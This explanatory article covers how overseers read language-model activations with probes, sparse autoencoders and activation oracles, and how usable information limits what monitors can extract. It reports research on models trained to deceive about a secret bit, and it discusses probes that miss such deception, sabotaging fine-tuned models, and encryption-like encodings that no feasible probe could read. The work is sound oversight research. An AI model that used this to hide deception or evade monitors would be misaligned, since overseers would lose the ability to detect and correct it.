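# What a model encodes and what an overseer can extract from it

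## What does it mean to read information from a model's activations?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Between the input and the prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information about the text and the model's upcoming answer. Researchers have built tools that recover some of this information from the activations, without relying on what the model writes.

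Reading a model's activations is useful because its written answers can be false or incomplete. A company may want to catch requests for help with a cyberattack before its model responds, and an outside auditor may want to know whether an answer is a lie. Both are overseers, meaning people or systems that try to learn what a model represents or intends. An overseer needs a reader, which is a procedure that takes activations and returns a label, a score or a text. A reader that runs while the model is in use is called a monitor. Activations can hold information that a given reader cannot extract, and to the overseer this looks much the same as the information being absent.

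### From text to activations

Most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. Each vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96).

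Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, so the vector for the word "it" can carry information about the noun it refers to. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector rather than replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

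Since every part only adds, the vector at any layer is a running total. Write h(0) for the vector a token started with, and a(k) and m(k) for what the attention part and the MLP of layer k contributed. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector after layer L is

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L).

This running total is the residual stream, and most methods for reading activations use it. Information that an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons (the units inside the MLPs) as the residual stream has dimensions. Many quantities therefore have to share the same numbers, and a single number in the vector may not stand for anything a person would recognise. A method has to find a combination of numbers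 that does, and it has to look at the right token and layer, because there is a separate vector for every token at every layer.

### Four kinds of reader

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. A probe is a classifier trained on a frozen model's activations to predict a chosen property. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score, which amounts to measuring how far the activation lies along one direction.

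A small nonlinear classifier passes the activation through one or more layers of its own before producing a score, so it can respond to combinations of features. For example, it can give a high score when exactly one of two features is on, which no weighted sum of the two can do. Some of these classifiers, called attention probes, also learn which tokens of a long text to weight most heavily.

Both kinds of classifier need someone to choose the property beforehand and supply labelled examples of it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a standard review, counts this among the method's shortcomings. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels, is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary commonly holds four to eight times as many directions as the activation has numbers, according to the survey *Understanding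 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). People or automated tools then work out what each direction stands for by looking at the texts on which it is active.

The newest tools for reading activations are language models. An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations. In an example from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the overseer takes three activations from layer 18 of a model processing a film review, inserts them at three placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, and then asks whether the sentiment is positive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which works without a question. One model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description.

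### Training and scoring a probe

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used this procedure at full scale to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The researchers collected prompts labeled as attack or harmless, ran Gemini on each, and stored the activations from one layer near the middle. They then adjusted the probe's weights, but not the language model's, until the probe's scores matched the labels as closely as possible.

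A good match on those prompts proves little, since a probe with enough weights can memorise them. So the team set the probe's threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm, on a second set of prompts and measured its errors on a third, with no prompt in more than one set. They also made the third set different from the others by including much longer prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Standard probes trained on short prompts did badly on the long ones. A probe's score on held-out data is therefore weaker evidence of how it will do on other kinds of data than of how it will do on similar data.

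Two of the usual measures of a probe are its true-positive rate and its false-positive rate. Suppose a probe for lies scores nine held-out answers. The four lies get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five honest answers get 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, the probe flags three of the four lies (a true-positive rate of 75%) and one of the five honest answers (a false-positive rate of 20%). Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches every lie but flags three honest answers, which raises the false-positive rate to 60%.

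AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. The four lies and five honest answers here form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The lies at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all five honest answers, the lie at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the lie at 0.3 scores higher than two, so 16 of the 20 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A score near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, so flipping its sign would make it nearly perfect.

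A monitor can have a good AUROC and still be useless. If 10,000 answers include ten lies, the probe above, with its threshold at 0.55, would catch seven or eight of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic when they chose their thresholds.

### Present, extractable, found, used

Early work on probes tended to conflate several claims. Belinkov recounts that researchers took a high score to mean that the model's representations were good or readable, or that the model used the probed property. They often took a low score to mean that the property was absent. One of these claims can be true when another is false, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) presents a game in which this can be observed.

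The model's instructions contain a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. Training rewarded the model for telling an ally the truth and rewarded it more for telling a rival the opposite. After this training, one version of Google's Gemma-2-9B answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation.

Information is *present*, or encoded, in a model's activations if some function can recover it from them, however complex that function is. This is a low bar. The vectors at the very bottom of the network already spell out the prompt, so a powerful enough reader could work out from them anything that follows from the prompt. There is also an upper limit, because, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, someone who has the model's weights can compute the activations from the text and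 so learns nothing further by reading them. In the game, the prompt states the bit outright, so the bit is present in the activations.

The bit is *extractable* only if at least one function in the reader's function class, the set of input-output rules the reader may use, can recover it. One such class is the set of all linear classifiers. When the prompt stated the bit, a linear probe could rank the trials perfectly from layer 4 onward. Jayabahu then changed the prompt so that the bit had to be inferred. The prompt gave the lengths of two queues and a rule, which set the bit to 1 if the first queue was longer on some trials and if it was shorter on others. Swapping either the queue lengths or the rule flips the bit, so no weighted sum of those two facts can track it. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a linear probe stayed at chance through layer 16, then rose to an AUROC of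 1.000 in later layers.

The activations for the prompt contained the information needed to work out the fact from the start. By the later layers, the network had combined this information into a result that a linear classifier could read. Jayabahu read only the last token of the prompt, so some of the delay may come from attention moving the information to that token. An overseer using a linear probe at layer 10 would still have missed the fact, even though the prompt fully determined it. Extractability is also a matter of degree, and a quantity called usable information measures it.

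Training may not find a suitable function even when one exists. Jayabahu took the model that deceived every rival and fitted a linear probe for the true bit using only ally trials. On held-out rival trials, at the last layer, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs of the model. A second linear probe, fitted on ally and rival trials together, scored 1.000 on the same activations. On ally trials, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe for either one fits the data equally well. On rival trials the two are opposites, and the first probe ranked those trials by something that correlated with the rewarded answer.

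The second probe had about twice as many training examples and also had labels for rival trials, so the comparison can't show how much each difference helped. It does show that a linear function for the true bit existed at that layer and that a sensible training procedure missed it. An overseer who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had erased the truth or hidden it. Flipping the probe's sign would have given 0.994, but the overseer could not have learned from the ally trials that the sign needed flipping.

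A separate question is whether the model *uses* the information. This model must use the bit somehow, since it reliably gives rivals the opposite, but it may use a different trace of the bit from the one the probe picks up. The usual check, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends, is to remove or change the information and see whether later computation changes. Jayabahu pushed the activations along the successful probe's direction, and on the fully deceptive Gemma model this turned at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. On a Qwen model, a stronger push made 57% of answers truthful on the rival trials where the bit was 1, but the push was the same on every trial, so it may just have made the model more likely to answer "1".

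Other experiments have also found differences between the information a probe can extract and the information a model uses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe recovered the correct answer from the last layer on 74% of trials where the model had answered incorrectly, compared with about 2% by chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects. Replacing middle-layer activations with those from another image changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from those same activations.

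### Why overseers cannot use any reader they like

Real overseers have limited computing power and limited labelled examples, so they may be unable to extract some of the information present in a model's activations. If both were unlimited, they could use any function to read the activations and could extract all the information present.

Cost matters most for monitors, because they have to run on every conversation. Kramár and colleagues note that having a second language model of similar ability check everything can double the cost. A probe uses activations the model has already computed, and their best probes matched language-model monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They favour running the probe on everything and passing only the uncertain cases to a language model. Passing on 8% of prompts gave fewer errors than either method alone, though with wide error bars.

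Labels are scarce where overseers most want them. The probe that succeeded in the secret-bit game needed examples of the model deceiving a rival, labeled with the truth, and Jayabahu concedes that nobody may have such examples for a model that has not yet been caught deceiving anyone. Outside auditors also depend on the developer for access to activations, which companies resist giving for fear of exposing trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated such auditors on four language models, with 100 to 3,000 queries per model and probes of 1,200 to 30,000 parameters. Access to just the hidden layer nearest the output accounted for most of the improvement in lie detection, while more data or a larger probe helped modestly. On types of lie that the probe had not trained on, extra layers did not always help, but performance kept improving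 with probe size.

Larger probes still need little compute compared with a language model, but their success is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues argue that if only a complex probe can recover a property, the overseer cannot easily tell whether the model represented the property or the probe worked it out from other features. This may not matter to someone who only wants an alarm that goes off at the right moments. But an overseer who wants to say what the model itself represents has reason to prefer a simple probe, even though it will miss things.

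## How much of the encoded information can a given reader use?

A simple probe misses some facts that a more complex one would find, so any claim about how much activations reveal must be about a particular reader. The standard measure of information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is the amount available to a reader with unlimited computing power. Usable information is a newer measure, in the same units, of the amount available to a reader with stated limits.

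### Mutual information and the unlimited reader

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a label Y that takes the value y with probability p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference:

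I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

If half of a model's answers are lies, activations that always reveal which ones are lies have 1 bit of mutual information with the label "lie".

Computing H(Y|X) for activations would require the true probability of each label given each activation, which nobody has. A probe that outputs probabilities gives a bound instead. Its loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. Its average loss on new data cannot be lower than H(Y|X), so the activations must contain at least H(Y) minus that loss in information about the labels. A lower loss gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They tested this approach on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using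 parts of speech as the labels. In English, the labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so by this estimate BERT's activations contained at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech.

They also showed why such a figure reveals little about BERT. The data processing inequality states that, for any function t,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Applying a function t to X can lose information about Y but cannot add any, because anyone who has X can compute t(X). Once the weights are fixed, a model's activations are a function of the input text, so they contain no information that the text lacks. If different texts always produce different activations, no information is lost either, so the activations contain as much information as the text. Pimentel and colleagues made that assumption and concluded that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about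 syntax as the sentence does.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved the assumption for the kind of transformer that most chatbots use. If the starting weights are random and training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, with probability one no two prompts give the same vector at the last token. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same vector. Their algorithm recovers a prompt by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the activation matches. Given the weights and the vectors at every position, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the small model GPT-2 without error, taking 28 seconds each on average. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

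This makes "present" a very weak claim. The theorem also covers an untrained network with random weights. Its activations for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" identify that sentence, and the sentence determines whether it is true. An untrained network's activations therefore have as much mutual information with the truth of a set of sentences as a trained model's do. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This is right for facts that the text determines, but it holds whether or not the model has computed them.

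The theorem allows the differences between activations to be small. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest vectors that Nikolaou and colleagues found were only 0.001 apart. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as a problem with one correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

Pimentel and colleagues found that their Basque probes did worse on BERT's activations (a loss of 0.36 bits) than on fixed word vectors (0.29 bits), which do not depend on the rest of the sentence. BERT's activations identify both the word and its context, so they cannot contain less information. The researchers attributed the result to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data, and called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

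### Overseers who do not know the weights

So far the weights have been fixed and known. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* works out what changes when the overseer does not know them. Write T for the text up to some token, A for all the activations up to that token, and θ for the weights. With the weights known, the text and the activations determine each other, so for any fact Y

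I(Y;A|θ) = I(Y;T|θ).

If the overseer does not know the weights, I(Y;A) can be larger than I(Y;T), because activations depend on the weights as well as the text and so carry information about both.

Suppose an auditor is equally likely to receive an ordinary model or a copy fine-tuned to sabotage certain tasks. The auditor writes the prompt without knowing which model it is, so the prompt has no mutual information with the model's identity. But the two models compute different activations from that prompt. An auditor who knew how the activations differ could gain up to 1 bit about which model it is before the model generates any output.

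This advantage does not extend to facts about the conversation. The paper proves that when the text so far determines a fact, such as what the user asked for, the activations contain no more information about it than the text does. A written description of one activation contains no more than the activation itself. The case for reading activations is therefore strongest for facts about the model, such as whether it is deliberately underperforming.

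An overseer who has the weights may still not know them in the sense the equation requires. The developer of the sabotaging model has a file of every weight, and a reader with unlimited computing power could work out the answer to the auditor's question from that file alone. But nobody can see the answer by looking at billions of numbers, so the developer may still learn a lot from activations that formally contain no new information.

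### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. It starts from a predictive family V, which is a function class whose members return probabilities. Each function f in V takes an input x, or no input at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for every possible label. Write f[x](y) for the probability that f gives to label y after receiving x. Then

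H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)],

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

E is the average over the data, and inf (the infimum) is the lowest value that functions in V reach or come arbitrarily close to. H_V(Y|X) is the loss of the best reader in the class when it has the activations, and H_V(Y|∅) is the loss of the best reader without them. Usable information, or V-information, is H_V(Y|∅) minus H_V(Y|X). If half of the answers are lies, the best reader without the activations gives each label a probability of ½ and has a loss of 1 bit. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.3 bits, the activations contain 0.7 bits that linear probes can use.

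The definition has one technical condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a function in V can output a particular set of probabilities, V must also contain a function that outputs those probabilities for every input. A linear probe meets this condition because it can set all its weights to zero and keep only its constant term. The condition guarantees that usable information is never negative, because a reader with the activations can still make the best prediction available without them. Usable information is zero when X and Y are independent.

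The guarantee holds only on average, so usable information can be negative for a single case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. For example, if a probe gives a lie only a ¼ probability of being one, when the base rate would have given it ½, the activation's usable information for that answer is −1 bit.

When V, the class of functions the reader can use, contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. Enlarging V never lowers the amount of usable information, as long as V can already predict the base rate. Mutual information is therefore the upper limit, and a reader restricted to a smaller class can use that much or less.

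### An example with two coins

Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, each +1 or −1, and let the label be their product, y = ab. The label is +1 when the flips match and −1 when they differ. It has an entropy of 1 bit, and a and b together determine it, so the mutual information between the pair (a, b) and y is 1 bit.

Now let the reader be logistic regression, a linear probe that converts its score into a probability. It computes s = w₁a + w₂b + c and gives y = +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Its loss on an example comes to log₂(1 + e^(−ys)), which is small when ys is large and positive. Across the four equally likely combinations, ys takes these values:

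- for a = +1, b = +1: w₁ + w₂ + c
- for a = +1, b = −1: −w₁ + w₂ − c
- for a = −1, b = +1: w₁ − w₂ − c
- for a = −1, b = −1: −w₁ − w₂ + c

The values of ys across the combinations add up to zero whatever the weights are. Because the loss curve bends upward, reducing the loss on some combinations never makes up for the increase on others. The average loss is therefore at least the loss at ys = 0, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The probe reaches this minimum by setting every weight to zero, which gives both labels a probability of ½. A reader without any input also has a loss of 1 bit, so the usable information for logistic regression is 1 − 1 = 0.

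If the probe also receives the product ab as an input and puts a weight w on it alone, then ys = w for every combination of a and b, and the loss is log₂(1 + e^(−w)). The loss is about 0.01 bits at w = 5 and approaches zero as w grows, so the usable information is now 1 bit.

The product ab adds nothing for an unlimited reader. The pair (a, ab) is a reversible rewriting of the pair (a, b), since multiplying a by ab gives back b, and mutual information never changes under such a rewriting. In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) object to using mutual information to choose representations because it rates a tangled encoding as highly as a linearly separable one, even if the reader is a logistic regression.

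Accuracy gives a different impression of the same example. Take the rule "guess +1 if a + b − 1 is positive, and −1 otherwise":

| a | b | y = ab | a + b − 1 | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 (right) |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 (right) |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 (right) |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 (wrong) |

The rule is right 75% of the time, although the information usable by logistic regression is 0 bits. If logistic regression used a + b − 1 as its score, its loss would be 0.45 bits on each correct guess and 4.40 bits on the wrong one. The average loss would be 1.44 bits, which is worse than ignoring the coins. The score's AUROC is only 0.5, because it ranks one of the two positive cases above both negative cases and the other below both.

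The 75% does reflect some information, but using it takes a slightly different reader. This kind of reader only checks which side of a line a point falls on and reports one fixed probability for each side. The best such reader gives the correct y a probability of 1 when both coins are +1, gives y = −1 a probability of ⅔ in the other three cases, and so extracts 0.31 bits. Both classes of reader are linear in the everyday sense, so calling a probe "linear" does not fully specify what information it can use.

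Limiting the size of a probe's weights also reduces how much information it can use. If the weight on ab may not exceed 1, the loss cannot fall below 0.45 bits, so only 0.55 bits are usable. Probes usually have some such limit, because standard training penalises large weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses an earlier observation that linear probes can often read the exclusive-or of two features (whether exactly one of them is on) from real models. The exclusive-or has the same pattern as the product of two coins, so some earlier computation in those models must have made it readable. In the paper's toy network, reading one feature takes weights of up to 4, and reading the exclusive-or takes weights of up to 13.3. A probe with a penalty on large weights would therefore tend to learn the single feature when both fit its training data.

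### How computation creates usable information

Adding the product to the inputs raised the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, and a neural network layer can also raise usable information. The data processing inequality does not hold for usable information, because a limited reader may be unable to do the processing itself. In Jayabahu's queue game, for example, the bit's mutual information with the prompt's activations stayed the same from layer to layer while the linearly usable part grew.

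*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that information should be defined relative to an observer with limited computing power. It supports this with the case of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are short and simple to describe, so by Shannon's measure AlphaZero gained almost no information from its training.

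Usable information can also be asymmetric, meaning that X may contain more of it about Y than Y contains about X. Mutual information, which assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, is always the same in both directions. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from a sufficiently large product in a reasonable time. For readers limited to fast computation, the primes therefore contain far more usable information about the product than the product contains about the primes.

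RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, relies on this difference, and Xu and colleagues use it as their extreme case. The encryption key is public, so the encrypted text determines the message, and a reader with unlimited time could recover it. For that reader, the encrypted text holds as much information about the message's topic as the message does. For any practical class of language-processing functions, the usable information is close to zero until someone decrypts the text. (A one-time pad, which masks a message with a secret random key of the same length, is different. Without the key, every message of that length remains possible, so the mutual information is zero as well.)

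A better probe would not help against good encryption. Finzi and colleagues give the cryptographic definition of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random key into a long string. No polynomial-time algorithm can do more than negligibly better than chance at telling this string from a truly random one. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If activations held a message masked by such a string, a reader with unlimited computing power could try every key until something intelligible appeared. A polynomial-time reader without the key would learn practically nothing, whatever its architecture and however many examples it had. No one has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on the conjecture that they do.

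A reader with the key to an encrypted file can use information that other readers cannot. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares such a file with the signals that leave the retina. Those signals contain enough information to identify the object a person is looking at, but identifying it takes much further processing. The person's brain can do this processing, but an outside observer with limited computing power may not be able to. Similarly, a model's later layers can use information that an overseer's probe cannot, as they did in the queue game.

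If one class of reader can use little of the encoded information, that is therefore only weak evidence that other classes can't use it either. Xu and colleagues tested this on three datasets about people. They trained networks to produce features that kept one class of neural network from predicting a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, and then checked whether other classes could predict it. The features mostly hid the attribute from the class used in training but leaked it to the others. Linear concept erasure has the same limitation by design, because it removes only what linear readers can use.

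### Estimating it from data

Overseers have a finite set of labelled examples rather than the true distribution. The natural estimate of usable information replaces each average in the definition with an average over those examples. Xu and colleagues prove how far off it can be. Suppose that the logarithms of the probabilities always stay between −B and B, and that there are N examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate differs from the true value by at most

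4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how closely the class can fit random noise on N examples. It is large for a class that can memorise its training data, and memorisation would make the estimate look better than it should. For many classes R_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

For linear readers that predict a number, Xu and colleagues give an explicit bound on the error in estimating usable information from N examples. If inputs, labels and weights all have length at most 1, the error is at most about 31.5/√N nats at 90% confidence (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 nats would take about 100,000 examples. The bound depends on the lengths of the vectors but not on their number of dimensions, which is convenient for activations with thousands of entries. It is a worst-case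 guarantee, and in one of their simulations about 100 examples were enough to recover how a set of variables depended on one another.

Mutual information is much harder to estimate in high dimensions, because it places no limit on the reader that would keep the set of candidate functions small. Xu and colleagues note that one popular estimator cannot produce a value above the logarithm of its batch size, and that the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

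Researchers usually fit a probe and measure its loss on held-out data. Apart from sampling error, this can only understate the usable information, since the fitted probe is at best as good as the best function in its class. A low loss therefore shows that the information is extractable, but a high loss may only mean that the probe was poor.

### Testing the definition on three boxes

Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* offers a thought experiment for checking whether a measure of this kind matches what people mean by knowledge, using a type of logic puzzle called 3SAT. A 3SAT puzzle has many true-or-false variables and many groups of three conditions, each requiring one variable to be true or to be false. Solving it means finding values for the variables that satisfy at least one condition in every group. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but nobody knows an efficient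 general method for finding one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Hewitt imagines three boxes that take in such formulas. The gold box prints a solution if the formula has one and a failing assignment if it doesn't. The unk box does the same in a private code, printing "blep" and "fren" in place of 1 and 0. A coin toss when the box was built decided which word stands for which digit. The id box prints a different whole number for every formula. Hewitt's intuition is that the gold box clearly has knowledge of the puzzles, the unk box has nearly as much, and the id box has none.

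Suppose a reader has a formula and one box's output, and has to say whether the formula has a solution. The formula alone determines the answer, so no box adds any mutual information, but the boxes differ greatly in how much they help a reader that can only do quick calculations. With the gold box, the reader substitutes the printed values into the formula and checks them. With the unk box, it tries both readings of the code, which takes twice as long. The id box's serial number gives it nothing to check. Usable information matches Hewitt's intuition here, and Hewitt summarizes the idea by saying that a system knows what it makes easier to predict.

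The agreement depends on the choice of reader. If V included a table listing the answer for every formula, the formula alone would be enough and even the gold box would add nothing. A high score from the box's output means little if the reader could have scored as highly from the formula alone. Conditional probing checks for this by giving one probe the baseline input and another both the baseline input and the activations.

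One objection is that a network would seem to gain knowledge whenever someone invented a better probe. Hewitt gives two possible replies. The first is to accept that knowledge, in this sense, depends on who is trying to extract it. The second is that the better method was always possible, so any successful extraction only sets a lower bound on what the network knows. An overseer has more reason to adopt the second, because under the first a model's knowledge would depend on the overseer's current tools.

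### What the measure leaves out

Usable information depends on the best function in a class, but training may produce a different one. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a game in which Bob supplies a representation and Alice trains a classifier on it. If the usable information is high, Alice's class contains a good classifier, but several classifiers may fit her training examples equally well and differ on new ones. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 images of handwritten digits that a network had learned to sort into odd and even. From the network's features, they could still train a classifier that did well on the training images and badly on new ones. Jayabahu's probe for the secret bit failed in a similar way after training only on ally trials, and no one could have predicted the failure from the amount of usable information on those trials.

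The measure also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Baker and colleagues distinguish information in a usable format from information that affects later processing, and stress that decoding can establish only the format. Hewitt accepts this limit because other people may adapt a network to use information that the original never used. But an overseer who wants to explain a particular answer needs to know what produced it.

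*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether the features a probe relies on also affect the model's behaviour. The probe classifies statements as true or false from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's score.

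## What does a successful probe show?

A probe can predict a property well because the model has computed it, or because the probe has derived it from simpler information in the activations, such as the identity of the word. For instance, most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that memorised a tag for each word would score well even if the activations encoded the word's identity but no grammar.

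### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. They used activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and English text in which annotators had given every word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag, keeping the overall mix of tags about the same. If "cat" was assigned "adverb", it kept that tag in every sentence. They then trained the same type of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags. These tags follow no rule, so a probe can do well on new sentences only by recognising words from its training data and recalling their tags. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

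| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding the large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on real tags may come from the probe's own capacity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags and prevented much of the memorising. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

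A probe with low selectivity can still be informative. One harder task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the random version, so its selectivity was slightly negative. But a simpler probe scored only 89.0% on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that it could not extract some of the information about sentence structure.

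Barez and colleagues (2026) still present control tasks as a baseline for probes. The random labels have to allow the same shortcut the probe could take on the real task, which is not always word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

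### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe, however complex it is. They reject the worry behind control tasks, which is that a probe may succeed because it learned the task and not because the activations encode the property. They call this a "false dichotomy" because a probe can learn a task only from information in the activations.

They also see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising. The ideal solution to a control task has no trained weights. It looks up each word's tag in the training data and guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. Maximising selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, although knowing a language partly means remembering facts about words.

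Hewitt and Liang gave an example of a complex probe misleading researchers. Their nonlinear probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, though annotators had marked it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe was combining two features, the plural ending and the word's status as a name, into a judgement that the model had not made. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe was more accurate overall than the linear one, so a researcher who relied on the linear probe would misread the activations more often.

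Another objection is that success on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is not a property of the probe alone. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with activations from ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with activations from its second, where words are presumably harder to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) extracts properties by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had found it the most selective.

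The best reason to be cautious about a successful probe is that a strong enough probe, given enough data, would also succeed on an untrained network, because even that network's activations identify the input. Hewitt and Liang came close to this result with an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. Their nonlinear probe tagged 97.1% of words correctly from that network's activations, compared with 97.3% from ELMo's first trained layer and 97.0% from its second. These scores alone would suggest that training the layers had achieved nothing.

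Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that a perfect probe gives insight into language and not into the activations. Using the best probes they could train, they compared BERT's activations with fixed word vectors in eleven languages, and recovered more information about part of speech from BERT in only five. For grammatical relations, BERT did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%. They wanted researchers to define ease of extraction, which defenders of simple probes also care about.

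### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a compromise: researchers may use a complex probe, but its complexity counts against the result. Suppose Alice has a set of activations with their labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they already share a probe that gives label y a probability p(y|x) after seeing activation x, she can do it in

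−Σ log₂ p(y|x)

bits, which is the probe's total loss. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so her message has to make up for that as well.

In the *variational code*, Alice sends the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The total length is the cost of the weights plus the cost of the labels. In the *online code*, she never sends the weights. She sends a small first block of t₁ labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels:

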